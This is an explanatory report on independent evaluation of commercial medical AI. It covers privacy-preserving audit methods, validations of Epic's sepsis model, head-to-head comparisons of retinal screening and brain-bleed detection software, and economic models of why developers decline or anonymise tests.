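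Outside researchers can learn more when a company runs their analysis on its private data. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes a 2023 project in which researchers used OpenMined's software to test whether the recommendation system of the video site Dailymotion favoured sexually suggestive videos. The researchers wrote their code using made-up records, Dailymotion reviewed it and ran it on the real ones, and the researchers received the results without seeing the data. They found that the system did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos.

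An outsider could use the same arrangement to find out whether any patient appears in both a developer's training scans and its test scans, or how accuracy varies by hospital. A self-driving company could answer questions about its driving logs without releasing them. But the company decides which records to load and which questions to allow, so a regulator would need a way to check that the records are complete.

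### What none of these methods proves

A perfectly secret test can still be bad, because hiding the cases from the developer also hides them from everyone who might notice wrong diagnoses. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that an independent body could accredit evaluators. Rajore and colleagues suggest checking the cases themselves, by having an auditor examine k of them chosen at random. If only a share q of the whole collection is sound, the chance that all k cases pass is about q^k. With 100 cases and q at 95%, that is 0.95^100, or 0.6%. An auditor who finds no fault in 100 cases can therefore be fairly confident that at least 95% of the collection is sound.

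The owner of the cases might cheat by replacing bad ones after learning which ones the auditor has picked. To prevent this, the owner first gives the auditor each case in the digital equivalent of a locked box, which hides the case and prevents the owner from changing it. The auditor then asks for the keys to 100 boxes. An enclave can later confirm that the test uses the same cases the owner locked, so the owner can't show the auditor one collection and use another in the test.

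This audit can catch faults that are visible in a single case, such as a wrong diagnosis, but it cannot establish that the cases are representative. All 1,000 mammograms might have correct labels and still come from one make of scanner, or from women of similar age. The evaluator can publish the mix of ages, scanners and disease without revealing any scan, and a hospital can compare that mix with its own patients. Cryptographic methods cannot determine whether the match is close enough, so someone still has to judge that.

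A test does not show that the version it used is the one on sale. A hospital with the software on its own computers can check this more easily by comparing the hash of its copy with the hash of the tested version. The hash has to cover the whole product, since the same weights with a different alert threshold will find a different number of cancers. If the product runs on the developer's server, the hospital has no copy to compare.

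South and colleagues suggest letting customers challenge the developer to prove which model produced a particular answer. The developer can give the answer at once and supply the proof later. If the developer secretly used a cheaper model for 5% of patients, 60 random challenges would have a 95% chance of catching at least one substitution. This would work only if the developer had agreed to answer challenges and somebody paid for the proofs. Every model update would also need a new hash and, ideally, a new test.

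Developers can also refuse to take part. Beers and Toner argue that companies can no longer treat privacy, security and intellectual property as "conclusive excuses" for refusing access. They work at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which OpenMined lists among the early supporters of its software. In 2025 their claim went beyond the evidence, since no pilot had yet protected a real commercial model. The Gemini test makes it easier to defend. But they point out that in every OpenMined project up to then, the company could reject any question it disliked. They want laws that would require companies to cooperate with important research, and mention a proposed US act that would make social media firms open internal data to approved researchers.

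Bucknall and colleagues warn that a badly written testing requirement could force developers to expose their models. A law could avoid this by requiring the test but letting the developer choose among approved methods of protection. A hospital could put the same condition in a purchase contract. A company that turned down every method would then have to give a reason other than secrecy, such as the cost of taking part or the legal risk of a poor score.

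## What outside tests of commercial medical AI have found

Developers have some reason to fear a poor score in outside tests. Researchers have independently tested only a small share of the medical AI on sale. Several of those products were less accurate than their developers had reported, and a few were about as accurate as reported.

### Epic's sepsis model

The best-known failure is Epic's sepsis model. Epic released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals installed it. That version was a regression formula that turned a patient's records into a risk score from 0 to 100.

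Epic's fact sheet reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*. The AUC measures accuracy as the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random patient who develops sepsis than to a random patient who does not. Guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect model would get 1. The measure covers all possible alert thresholds, so it does not depend on which one a hospital picks.

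*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested a proprietary sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Sepsis occurred in 7% of them. The study excluded scores from after a clinician had already intervened, and found an AUC of 0.63. The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases, yet it raised an alert in 18% of all stays. In 1,000 stays, it would raise an alert in about 180, including only about 23 of the 70 stays with sepsis.

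Part of the gap comes from how each side defined sepsis. Epic counted every case that a hospital billed as sepsis. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that Karandeep Singh, one of the study's leaders, objected that billing varies between hospitals and departments. The Michigan team used public-health surveillance criteria, along with billing codes backed by signs of inflammation and organ failure within six hours of each other, according to ACDIS's *Roughly 10% discrepancy in software sepsis prediction model, JAMA says*. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh accepted that Epic "isn't wrong" in its own analysis. But a bill does not record when sepsis began, which matters a great deal for an early-warning tool.

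Epic disputed the study, complaining that the researchers had tested a hypothetical set-up with a low threshold and without the tuning a hospital should do first (Jercich, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). The objection about the threshold is weak, because a low threshold should catch more cases and so cannot explain why the model missed two-thirds of them. The threshold also has no effect on the AUC. The objection about tuning is more reasonable, although many hospitals had never checked their models on local patients, let alone tuned them.

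Epic also cited a study of 11,500 patients in which its system was associated with a 4% reduction in deaths among people with sepsis. Even a mediocre model could save lives if it made staff pay more attention to sepsis. But the reduction could have had other causes, such as a hospital improving its sepsis care in the same period.

Results from later tests of the first version varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports a range of 0.47 to 0.83 across outside studies, so one hospital could have confirmed Epic's figure while another found the model no better than guessing. A study of more than 800,000 patient visits at nine hospitals found that the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends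 on hospital factors*.

Another Michigan team tested whether the model could identify sepsis that doctors did not already suspect. The model's inputs included whether the patient was receiving antibiotics, which doctors order when they suspect an infection. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time with data from the whole stay. This fell to 62% with only data from before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% with only data from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, close to the 50% expected by chance.

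### The second version

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction tool in November 2022. It uses a more flexible model, trains on each hospital's own records and replaces billing codes with a standard clinical definition of sepsis, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026). These changes address much of the earlier criticism.

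*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested Epic's updated model on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. Epic staff told the researchers in an online meeting that the company's own tests at three sites had given an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86. For the last two columns of the table below, the researchers set the threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases in the study.

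| Health system | AUC | Threshold score | Share of flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

Epic's figures held up this time. The lowest result is just under Epic's range, and two are well above it. The first version, running silently on the same patients, scored between 0.65 and 0.84 and did worse than the newer one at every site. The table also supports local checks, because a threshold of 37 suits Emory but would miss many more cases at Michigan.

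The test's limits probably make the model look better than it is. Epic advises hospitals not to rely on scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, so the researchers left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that time. At Michigan these were 30% of all sepsis cases, so a threshold that catches 60% of the rest catches only about 42% of the total. Staff could also see the alerts during the study. If an alert prompted a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, that patient became more likely to meet the study's definition of sepsis, although the overall sepsis rate did not change.

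The AUCs in the table also treat each hospital visit as one prediction. The model recalculates its score every 15 minutes, so a ten-day stay produces 960 scores, each of which could trigger an alert. When the researchers tested whether each score predicted sepsis within four hours, the AUC fell to between 0.75 and 0.86. With a 12-hour window, staff would handle 21 to 35 alerts for each correct one.

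As of August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the second version, but more than 100 organisations still used the first and so did not benefit from the improvements.

### Seven eye-screening systems without names

Several companies sell software that looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the blood vessels at the back of the eye that can cause blindness. People with diabetes have their retinas photographed regularly, and a trained grader decides which cases are referable, meaning that the patient needs to see a specialist. The task suits outside testing because screening programmes hold millions of graded photographs.

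In a 2021 study, Lee, Yanagihara and colleagues compared seven systems from five companies, using photographs of 23,724 US veterans. Sensitivity for referable disease ranged from 51.0% to 85.9%, so the least sensitive system missed nearly half of the patients who needed a specialist. Specificity ranged from 60.4% to 83.7%. Cleland, Tufail and colleagues (2025) say in *Independent and openly reported head-to-head comparative validation studies of AI medical devices* that the results were worse than those from the companies' in-house tests.

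Lee and colleagues did not name the seven products, at the companies' request, so a clinic that owned one could not tell whether it had the best or the worst. Cleland and colleagues compare this to finding in a cancer trial that a drug prolongs life and then not naming the drug.

Published studies of named products report much better results. *Artificial intelligence for diabetic retinopathy in low-income and middle-income countries* (Cleland, Rwiza and colleagues, 2023) reviewed studies that tested a system on data separate from its training data. Where the study named the product or its developer, sensitivity for referable disease ranged from 83.3% to 100%. Of these 31 studies, 16 had authors who declared a direct interest in the software or the company, and the company paid for nine. The populations, cameras and definitions differ from those in the US study, so the gap does not prove that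 companies publicise only their good results.

A Finnish comparison found even larger differences between products. Kubin, Huhtinen and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of 21 artificial intelligence algorithms in automated diabetic retinopathy screening*, invited 24 providers, and 21 completed the study on the understanding that nobody would learn which provider each result belonged to. Sensitivity ranged from 13.3% to 96.7% and specificity from 20% to 100%.

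These extremes need some caution. There were only 156 patients, and the percentages imply that about 60 had referable disease, so a measured sensitivity of 80% could easily be off by ten percentage points. All the pictures came from one handheld camera, whose maker employed one of the researchers. Only eight of the 21 systems had a CE mark, so some of the worst results may come from software that no European clinic could buy.

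### How the English study worked

The best test so far took place in London. In *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (2025), Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues ran eight commercial systems on the same set of about 1.2 million images from 202,886 screening visits, and published the results under the products' names. Public bodies and charities paid for the study, and the team declared no commercial interest in any of the systems.

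England's screening programme has more than 12 million of these images to grade each year, and up to three people look at each patient's set. The researchers wanted to know whether software could do the first sort, setting aside patients with no sign of disease and passing the rest to human graders. A false positive would then take up a grader's time but would not send a healthy person to hospital.

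*Methodology for independent evaluation of algorithms for automated analysis of medical images* (Fajtl, Welikala and colleagues, 2024) describes how a team recruited companies for such an evaluation. The team looked for systems that had, or were about to get, the European mark for this class of device. It first wrote to 22 companies in May 2022, and 18 expressed interest. Five had confirmed by December and three more joined by July 2023, so eight of the 25 companies eventually invited took part. The other 17 stayed out for reasons that included the work of adapting their software and, in at least one case, doubts about how well it would perform. Those 17 included Google and Digital Diagnostics, whose product was the first autonomous AI device to get FDA authorization.

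Each participating company signed an agreement to use the sample images only to prepare its software and to delete them afterwards. The researchers then sent the company images from 1,000 old screening visits, without the grades, from patients who were not in the main test. The company sent back its system in a container, a sealed bundle that holds a program and everything it needs to run. If the company wished, the researchers signed an agreement to protect the software.

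The researchers installed the container on a server inside a trusted research environment at Homerton hospital in east London. It had to run offline, so it could not send images back to its maker. Before the main test, the researchers repeated the sample run and compared the answers with the company's own, as NIST does, so that a company could not later blame a bad score on a faulty installation.

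The main test used every screening visit in north-east London in 2021 and 2022, regardless of photograph quality. No developer had used images from this screening centre to build its system. The human grades were stored separately, and the researchers later matched them to the software's results using coded patient numbers. NEC, one of the eight companies, also supplies the database that holds the centre's images and grades, so it matters more in NEC's case that the server was offline and that the system was built without the centre's images.

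The team chose a test of this size to compare ethnic groups fairly. The rarest and most serious form of the disease occurs in about 1% of visits. In 200,000 visits, the team expected about 600 such cases among white patients, 600 among South Asian patients and 300 among Black patients. If a system caught 96% of the cases in each group, the lower bound of the 95% confidence interval would be 94.1% for the two larger groups and 93.1% for Black patients. With half as many visits, the results for Black patients would have been much less certain.

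It took between 96 and 460 days after a company was invited to get a working, verified installation. Companies needed 121 days on average to prepare their software, and fixing faults took another 101. Several products normally run in the cloud, and their makers struggled to get them working offline. There was no standard interface, so everyone had to write new code for the study.

Running the software was quicker. The fastest system finished in 13.5 hours, while the slowest, at 45 seconds per visit, would have taken 105 days if the researchers had not cut this to 15 days by running several copies at once. Fajtl and colleagues think a standard interface and a secure cloud server would have avoided many of the problems. The full results appeared more than three years after the first invitations, by which time a company could well have replaced the version it submitted.

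### What the English study found

The study divides referable disease into three groups. About 76% of cases were mild retinopathy with signs of damage near the centre of the retina. The other two groups are moderate-to-severe retinopathy, which is more dangerous, and proliferative disease, the most serious kind, in which fragile new blood vessels grow and can bleed.

| System | Sensitivity, all referable disease | Sensitivity, moderate to severe | Sensitivity, proliferative | Healthy people flagged | All visits flagged |
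|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEC | 98.7% | 99.8% | 99.5% | 61.4% | 73% |
| EyeArt | 98.2% | 99.8% | 99.4% | 26.4% | 48% |
| Eyecheckup AI | 95.8% | 99.6% | 97.5% | 50.6% | 65% |
| OphtAI | 89.8% | 98.5% | 95.8% | 13.2% | 34% |
| DRISTi | 87.2% | 98.0% | 98.7% | 38.9% | 50% |
| Remidio | 87.0% | 98.9% | 97.1% | 8.6% | 28% |
| MONA | 84.2% | 98.4% | 96.8% | 4.3% | 23% |
| Retmarker | 83.7% | 96.7% | 97.7% | 18.2% | 33% |

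Every system was good at finding the dangerous forms of retinopathy. They differed far more in how many healthy people they would send for human grading. Of every 1,000 people with no visible retinopathy, MONA would send 43 and NEC would send 614. Buying MONA would cut a screening programme's human grading by about 77%, compared with about 26% for NEC.

Some of these differences reflect where each company set its threshold. NEC's system catches nearly every case but flags most people, while MONA's misses more cases but flags fewer people. Thresholds do not explain all the differences, because EyeArt found more referable disease than Eyecheckup AI and also raised fewer false alarms.

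The English programme considers a human grader adequate if their sensitivity for referable disease is above 85% and their specificity is above 80%. MONA and Retmarker fall just short on sensitivity. The other six meet the sensitivity standard, but only Remidio also meets the specificity standard, with 80.9%. The specificity standard exists to prevent needless hospital referrals, so it matters less for software that only decides which images a person should look at.

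Most of the missed cases were mild, and human graders often disagree on those too. Among 18,887 referable cases in people who still had good eyesight, each system missed between 5 and 24 that needed an urgent referral. Rudnicka and colleagues conclude that systems which match human graders on the more serious grades are safe to use for the initial sorting of cases.

First-line human graders marked 95.4% of moderate-to-severe cases and 95.8% of proliferative cases as referable, and all eight systems matched or beat both figures. The comparison slightly favours the software, because it got credit for flagging any retinopathy or for failing to read the image, while the graders got credit only for saying that the patient needed referral. In the current service, a second person checks every case in which the first grader sees any retinopathy, even if that grader underrates it. Graders noticed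 some retinopathy in 99.4% of moderate-to-severe cases and 98.4% of proliferative ones, and only NEC and EyeArt beat both of those figures.

The study also has a bias in the other direction. A second person checks only 10% of the cases in which the first grader sees no disease. If the first grader missed disease in the other 90%, that mistake becomes the official answer, and the study counts a false alarm against software that correctly detects the disease. The human figures are therefore too high as well, by an amount the study cannot measure.

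Rudnicka and colleagues found no systematic differences by ethnicity, sex or deprivation in how well the systems detected serious disease. Performance varied more with age. MONA's sensitivity for all referable disease was 90.2% in people under 30 but 76.2% in those aged 75 and over. Among people with no referable disease, DRISTi flagged 25% of those aged 30 to 44 and 66% of those aged 75 and over. Cataracts and small pupils often spoil photographs of older people's eyes, and human graders also do worse on these photographs.

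The study did not set out to check each company's advertised accuracy, but EyeArt's results can be roughly compared with those from an earlier test. In a study of 301 people in India, which Cleland, Rwiza and colleagues included in their review, an earlier version had a sensitivity of 99.3% and a specificity of 68.8%. In London, the newer version had a sensitivity of 98.2% and a specificity of 60.2%. The versions, patients and definitions differ, but sensitivity was clearly still high in the much larger London test, and there were still many false alarms.

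The study provides good evidence about these eight products but much weaker evidence about the other 17, because the eight companies may not be typical. They chose to enter knowing they would be named, so they probably expected to do reasonably well. The study also covers just one screening centre, although its population is unusually mixed.

### Three systems that look for bleeding in the brain

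Products for the same task can also differ greatly in emergency radiology, where a missed case can be fatal. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* (Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues, 2026) compared three systems that flag bleeding on head CT scans. All three had FDA clearance and a CE mark, and hospitals worldwide use them. The researchers used consecutive scans from five months in 2022 at a large emergency hospital in Stockholm. Of 3,902 patients, 176 had a bleed.

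Aidoc, an Israeli company, let the researchers name it. The other two companies asked to stay anonymous, citing commercial confidentiality.

| Reader | Bleeds found, out of 176 | Sensitivity | Specificity | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 108 | 61.4% | 97.2% | 105 |
| System B | 112 | 63.6% | 97.5% | 94 |
| Aidoc | 159 | 90.3% | 99.0% | 39 |
| First radiologist | 152 | 86.4% | 99.4% | 21 |
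| Second radiologist | 168 | 95.5% | 99.5% | 17 |

The first radiologist was usually a trainee on call, and a specialist read the scan again within a few days. Aidoc did about as well as the trainees. The two unnamed systems missed more than a third of the bleeds and raised more false alarms than Aidoc, so changing their thresholds alone would not make them as accurate as Aidoc. System A's most common error was mistaking the falx, a normal fold of tissue between the two halves of the brain, for blood.

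A hospital would use such software alongside a radiologist, so it matters whether the software catches bleeds that the radiologist misses. Aidoc flagged 17 of the 24 bleeds that the first radiologist had missed, while systems A and B flagged three each. Adding Aidoc to the first radiologist's reading would raise sensitivity from 86.4% to 96.0%, about the same as adding a second human reading. Järlevi and colleagues acknowledge that this is a best case, because it assumes that the radiologist accepts every correct alert and dismisses every false one.

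The method was weaker than the English one. The hospital sent the scans to the companies, which ran the software and returned the answers, so the researchers had to trust that each company had used its standard product. The three companies have also now seen those scans. Nobody rechecked scans that both radiologists and all three systems had called clear, so the figures leave out any bleed that all five missed, which makes everyone's sensitivity look slightly too high. All the scanners came from one manufacturer.

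None of these problems is likely to explain a gap of nearly 30 percentage points between products that read the same scans. Hospitals that own system A or B can't tell from the study that they should worry, and no one can compare the 61.4% with what that company tells its customers.

### Failed claims and untested ones

Showing that a developer's claim has failed requires both the claim and an outside test of the same thing. Both exist for the first Epic model, though the developer and the outside testers measured sepsis differently. Both also exist for the seven systems that Lee and colleagues tested, but only as an anonymous group. For most other products, at least one is missing.

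Järlevi and colleagues cite a survey that found peer-reviewed evidence of efficacy for only 36 of 100 radiology AI products on the market. Public FDA documents do not supply all the missing evidence. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) covers 691 devices that reached the US market by 2023. Documents for 53% of them gave details of a study, and six described a randomized trial. Where the documents stated a sample size, the median was 300. In a study of 300 patients, 30 of whom had the disease, a measured sensitivity of 90% could be more than ten points too high or too low.

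Evidence about patients' health is even scarcer. In the August 2026 review *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues examined devices that the FDA had authorized by December 2025. They searched the FDA's online summaries for trial registrations and a medical database for published studies. They linked 34 devices to a registered trial. Twelve had a peer-reviewed publication, and three had a trial whose main outcome was one that matters directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or readmission to hospital. Only three of the 1,059 radiology devices had a registered trial.

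Companies sponsored 32 of the 34 trials. In 28 of them, the main result was diagnostic accuracy or another indirect measure, and nine trials had fewer than 100 participants. So even the devices with a registered trial mostly lack evidence that they make patients healthier.

The review's method does not fully support its title. The search would miss a trial if the company had not registered it, or if the FDA summary did not mention it and the device's name did not appear in the database. The authors acknowledge that they may have missed such trials, as well as companies' unpublished tests, so their figure of three is best read as the number they could find. They also had no comparison group of ordinary medical devices, many of which reach the market by the same 510(k) route with little evidence from patients.

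It also doesn't show whether the other 1,354 work. A company that obtained clearance by showing similarity to an older product may never have claimed that its software saves lives, so there may be no such claim to test. Some devices may not need an outcome trial. A program that measures the volume of a heart chamber can be useful if its measurements are right, and a test of accuracy would establish that. The lack of a trial is more serious for a sepsis alarm, which helps only if staff respond in time and the treatment works.

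These studies can't be used to estimate what share of medical AI would fail an outside test, because researchers picked Epic's model for its wide use in hospitals and the companies in the comparisons had agreed to take part. The results show that two products with the same regulatory clearance can differ by 30 percentage points in sensitivity, and that a hospital often can't tell from public information whether it is buying the more or the less sensitive one.

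## Why developers decline tests or ask not to be named

Sometimes a hospital can learn only that a product's developer declined an independent test or took one on condition of anonymity. Supporters of outside testing tend to see this as a warning sign, while developers may say that the test wasn't worth the trouble. Economic models developed since about 1980, for goods as different as diamonds and company shares, give some idea of how much a buyer can infer from a refusal.

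### If disclosure cost nothing

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller of closed boxes that each hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many apples are in each box, and anyone can count them after the sale, so the seller can keep quiet but can't get away with lying. A buyer who reads "at least six apples" on a label should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven could have charged more by writing "at least seven". By the same reasoning, the buyer should conclude that a box with no label is empty. The seller therefore gains nothing by being vague and writes the true number.

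Competing companies face the same pressure to disclose. Suppose the quality of their products is spread evenly from 0 to 100, each company knows its own, and buyers pay what they expect a product to be worth. If no company publishes proof of its quality, buyers pay 50 for any product, so companies above 50 do better by publishing. Once they have, the remaining products average 25, so companies between 25 and 50 publish too. After ten rounds, only companies below 0.1 have not published. Economists call this process unravelling.

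*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) models a salesman who can withhold data but not falsify it. If communication is free and the buyer can detect that the salesman is withholding something, the buyer assumes the missing data is very unfavourable, so the salesman's best response is to disclose everything. The second condition often fails in medical AI, because a hospital that finds no independent result for a product usually can't tell whether the developer refused a test or was never offered one.

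### What a cost changes

Entering a test takes money and staff time. Jovanovic (1982), in *Truthful Disclosure of Information*, studied sellers who must pay to disclose information, and Robert Verrecchia (1983) studied managers deciding what to tell investors when disclosure has a cost.

Let the cost be c, in the same units as quality. A company of quality q is left with q − c if it publishes. If every company below some level t stays silent, buyers pay t/2 for a silent product. A company exactly at t does equally well either way:

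t − c = t/2, so t = 2c

| Cost of disclosure | Companies that stay silent | Average quality of silent products | Average quality of disclosed products |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Almost none | Close to 0 | 50 |
| 10 | Lowest 20% | 10 | 60 |
| 30 | Lowest 60% | 30 | 80 |
| 50 or more | All | 50 | None disclosed |

If publishing costs 30, a company whose product has quality 55 would keep only 25 after publishing, but it can sell the product for 30 if it stays silent. It is therefore right to stay silent, even though its product is better than most. Buyers should still think less of a product when its company stays silent, but they would be wrong to assume the worst.

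The cost of disclosure is also a greater burden for small companies. If disclosure costs a small company 30 and a large one 10, and buyers can tell the companies apart, products with undisclosed results have an average quality of 30 if they come from small companies and 10 if they come from large ones. Based on cost alone, a refusal from Google therefore suggests a lower-quality product than a refusal from a start-up.

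Jovanovic concluded that companies disclose more than is good for society, and he found no case for making disclosure compulsory. In the example, publishing raises the price of some products and lowers the price of others, but it doesn't improve any of them. When disclosure costs 10 per product, 80% of companies pay for it, so the average across all products is 8. Compulsory disclosure would raise that average to 10. Jovanovic warned that his results seem to depend on special features of the model, especially the assumption that sellers cannot misrepresent their products. Medicine also differs from the model because patients suffer much of the harm when a hospital buys a bad product.

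In real markets, unravelling often stops early. Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, describe the American market for salad dressing before the law required nutrition labels. Many makers of fattier dressings left the fat content off the bottle. Printing it would have cost very little, so cost can't be the main explanation. The unlabelled dressings varied widely in fat content, and the fattiest lost sales once labels became compulsory, so shoppers had apparently not assumed the worst about dressings without labels.

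Health maintenance organisations, a type of US health insurance plan, offer a closer parallel to anonymous AI tests. Only about half of them voluntarily disclosed their quality through a national accreditation body. Some plans went through the measurement but told the body not to publish the results under their names. Plans that allowed publication were better on average, but some unnamed plans were better than some named ones.

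### Companies with a reputation to lose

Unravelling also depends on sellers knowing how good their products are. A developer knows its own test results but can't be sure how its software will do on another hospital's scans, so it takes a risk by agreeing to an independent test.

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2009) studied people who choose what evidence to gather and must then report whatever they find to an audience. New evidence cannot help these people if the audience would already do what they want, because it could only change the audience's mind for the worse.

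Suppose hospitals buy a product when they think it has at least a 70% chance of meeting their standard, and an independent test would show whether it does. Hospitals give an established company's product an 80% chance because of the company's reputation. Without a test, they all buy it. With one, there is a 20% chance that the product fails and nobody buys it, so the company expects to lose a fifth of its sales. Hospitals give a newcomer's product a 50% chance, so without a test the newcomer sells nothing, and with one it has a 50% chance of selling to every hospital.

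The newcomer has every reason to take the test, and the established company has good reason to refuse, even though its product is more likely to meet the standard. The cost argument suggests the opposite about large companies. But the established company benefits from refusing only if hospitals overlook the refusal. If refusing lowered their estimate that its product meets the standard from 80% to below 70%, the company would lose all its sales and would do better to take the test.

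A large enough prize could also persuade the company to take the test. If passing would bring a new contract worth a fraction v of its present sales, its expected sales with the test are 0.8 × (1 + v) times the present level. This is an improvement, and the company should enter, if v is more than 0.25.

The newcomer wants a test but would prefer a lenient one. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's own example, a prosecutor faces a judge who knows that only 30% of defendants are guilty. By designing the investigation carefully and reporting it honestly, the prosecutor can still get a conviction 60% of the time. The newcomer's best test, by the same method, would pass every product that meets the standard and three in seven of those that don't. A hospital that knew this would put the chance that a passing product is good at

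0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 3/7) = 70%

which is just enough for it to buy. The newcomer would make its sale 71% of the time, compared with 50% under a test that caught every bad product. A company can therefore gain by designing its own test even when buyers understand exactly how it did so.

### Who entered the English eye-screening study

The English comparison of eye-screening software can be used to check these predictions, because the researchers named all 25 companies they invited, not just the eight that took part. Google and Digital Diagnostics stayed out, as one would expect of companies with a reputation to protect. But Eyenuk entered its EyeArt system, which a 2019 study of more than 100,000 screening visits had already examined, and NEC entered although the screening centre was already its customer. Many smaller firms also stayed out, as did Scottish Health Innovations, which commercialises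 inventions from Scotland's public health service. Reputation may explain a few of the absences, but probably not most.

Fear of copying explains little of the developers' reluctance, because the researchers had no product to sell and were willing to sign a confidentiality agreement. But they did hold a complete working copy of each program, which might worry a company that normally runs its software only on its own servers.

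The workload is a more convincing explanation. Fajtl and colleagues report that companies took 48 to 269 days to deliver their software, and that checking and repairing it took another 8 to 218 days. Some companies also said their software needed images larger than 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, but the London collection contained smaller ones. The smaller images caused no apparent trouble, but companies could not have known that when deciding whether to enter.

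The offline rule may also have kept some companies out. All eight participants said their systems could run both offline and in the cloud, but that isn't independent evidence of the rule's effect, because only companies whose systems could run offline were able to take part.

Companies also had no guaranteed reward for taking part. The team wanted to inform the English screening programme's choice of software, but its published accounts include no promise to buy from the companies that did best. Rudnicka and colleagues cite their earlier estimate that using software for the first sort could save the health service £8 million to £10 million a year. If the programme paid that entire saving to one supplier, a company that put its chance of winning at one in eight would expect, on average, £1 million to £1.25 million a year. That could justify months of engineering at a small firm, but it would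 be a very small sum for Google.

There is some direct evidence that companies feared a poor result. Fajtl and colleagues list doubts about performance on the London data among the recorded reasons for withdrawal, along with a company being unable to deliver within six months and an algorithm not giving results specific to diabetic retinopathy. They don't say which companies gave which reason, or how many gave each. Rudnicka and colleagues say only that others "might have declined" because they feared a poor result. A system whose developer doubted it would do well in London might still do well where its customers use it, if it was built for other cameras or patients.

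Most of the invited companies expressed interest at first, but many dropped out when they had to sign up and prepare their software. Practical obstacles probably explain much of this, though once the test became a real prospect, some companies might also have thought harder about how well their software would do.

A single refusal is weak evidence that a product is poor, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose half of the 25 products were poor, and that makers of poor products refused 80% of the time and makers of good ones 56% of the time. These rates are invented, but they give the actual overall refusal rate of 68%. A product whose maker refused would then have a 59% chance of being poor (0.40 / 0.68), up from 50% before the refusal. A hospital would be justified in asking that company some questions, but not in rejecting its product.

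### Whether to name every company

In *Independent and openly reported head-to-head comparative validation studies of AI medical devices*, Cleland and colleagues propose that evaluators admit only companies that agree to have their results published under their names. They also propose that evaluators publish a list of every company they invited and how each responded. The list would show buyers which companies declined, meeting Milgrom's condition that buyers can detect when a seller is withholding information.

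The English study came close to this. Its list shows who took part but doesn't match the other 17 companies with their reasons, so readers can't tell a company that doubted its own software from one whose software does a different job. The list describes the companies as "potentially" having the right European mark, so some may not have qualified. A fairer list would leave out products that don't suit the test and print each remaining company's explanation beside its name. Companies would choose the least embarrassing explanation, but customers could then ask them about it.

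Being named probably discourages companies from taking part. Almost nine in ten of the providers invited to the anonymous Finnish comparison completed it, compared with about a third in England. The Finnish test was far smaller and probably less work, so anonymity may not explain the whole difference.

The workload cannot explain why companies that do take a test ask to stay anonymous, as they did in the American eye-screening study and the Stockholm study of brain bleeds. Aidoc, the only company named in Stockholm, had the most accurate system. This fits the unravelling model, though three companies are too few to prove much. A poor score is the most obvious reason to want anonymity, but not the only one. Dranove and Jin describe a model in which two rivals both withhold information about their quality because publishing it would force them to compete harder on price.

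Cleland and colleagues accept that their rule may attract an unrepresentative group of companies. Rudnicka and colleagues add that the eight companies in their study may have developed their systems on populations like London's, which could have improved their results. This is a serious problem for judging how good such software is in general, and an anonymous test with more entrants would answer that question better. It matters much less to a hospital choosing among the eight, because the absence of other companies does not make MONA's or EyeArt's score less accurate. Companies do have to agree to publication before they see their scores, as in NIST's tests, or the published table would contain only good results.

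Cleland and colleagues acknowledge that companies that already have evidence for their claims take a commercial risk by entering another test, but argue that an independent result would make those claims more credible and show developers what to improve. Added credibility will appeal more to newcomers than to a company whose customers already believe it.

A regulator could instead require developers to take part. Dranove and Jin discuss models in which companies investigate less if they must disclose what they find. A drug maker, for example, might run fewer studies of side effects. This is less of a problem when an outsider runs the test, because the company can't avoid a bad result by not looking for one. Publishing results can also improve what companies sell. After Los Angeles County introduced hygiene grade cards for restaurants in 1998, hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell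 by 20%. The fall came mainly from better hygiene in restaurants and in people's own kitchens, and little of it from diners switching to cleaner restaurants.

But published results have little effect if buyers ignore them. When the US government published ratings of health plans for its retired employees, only 0.7% of the retirees switched plans because of them. A national screening programme is better placed to use published results, because it has expert staff and makes one large purchase on behalf of millions of patients.

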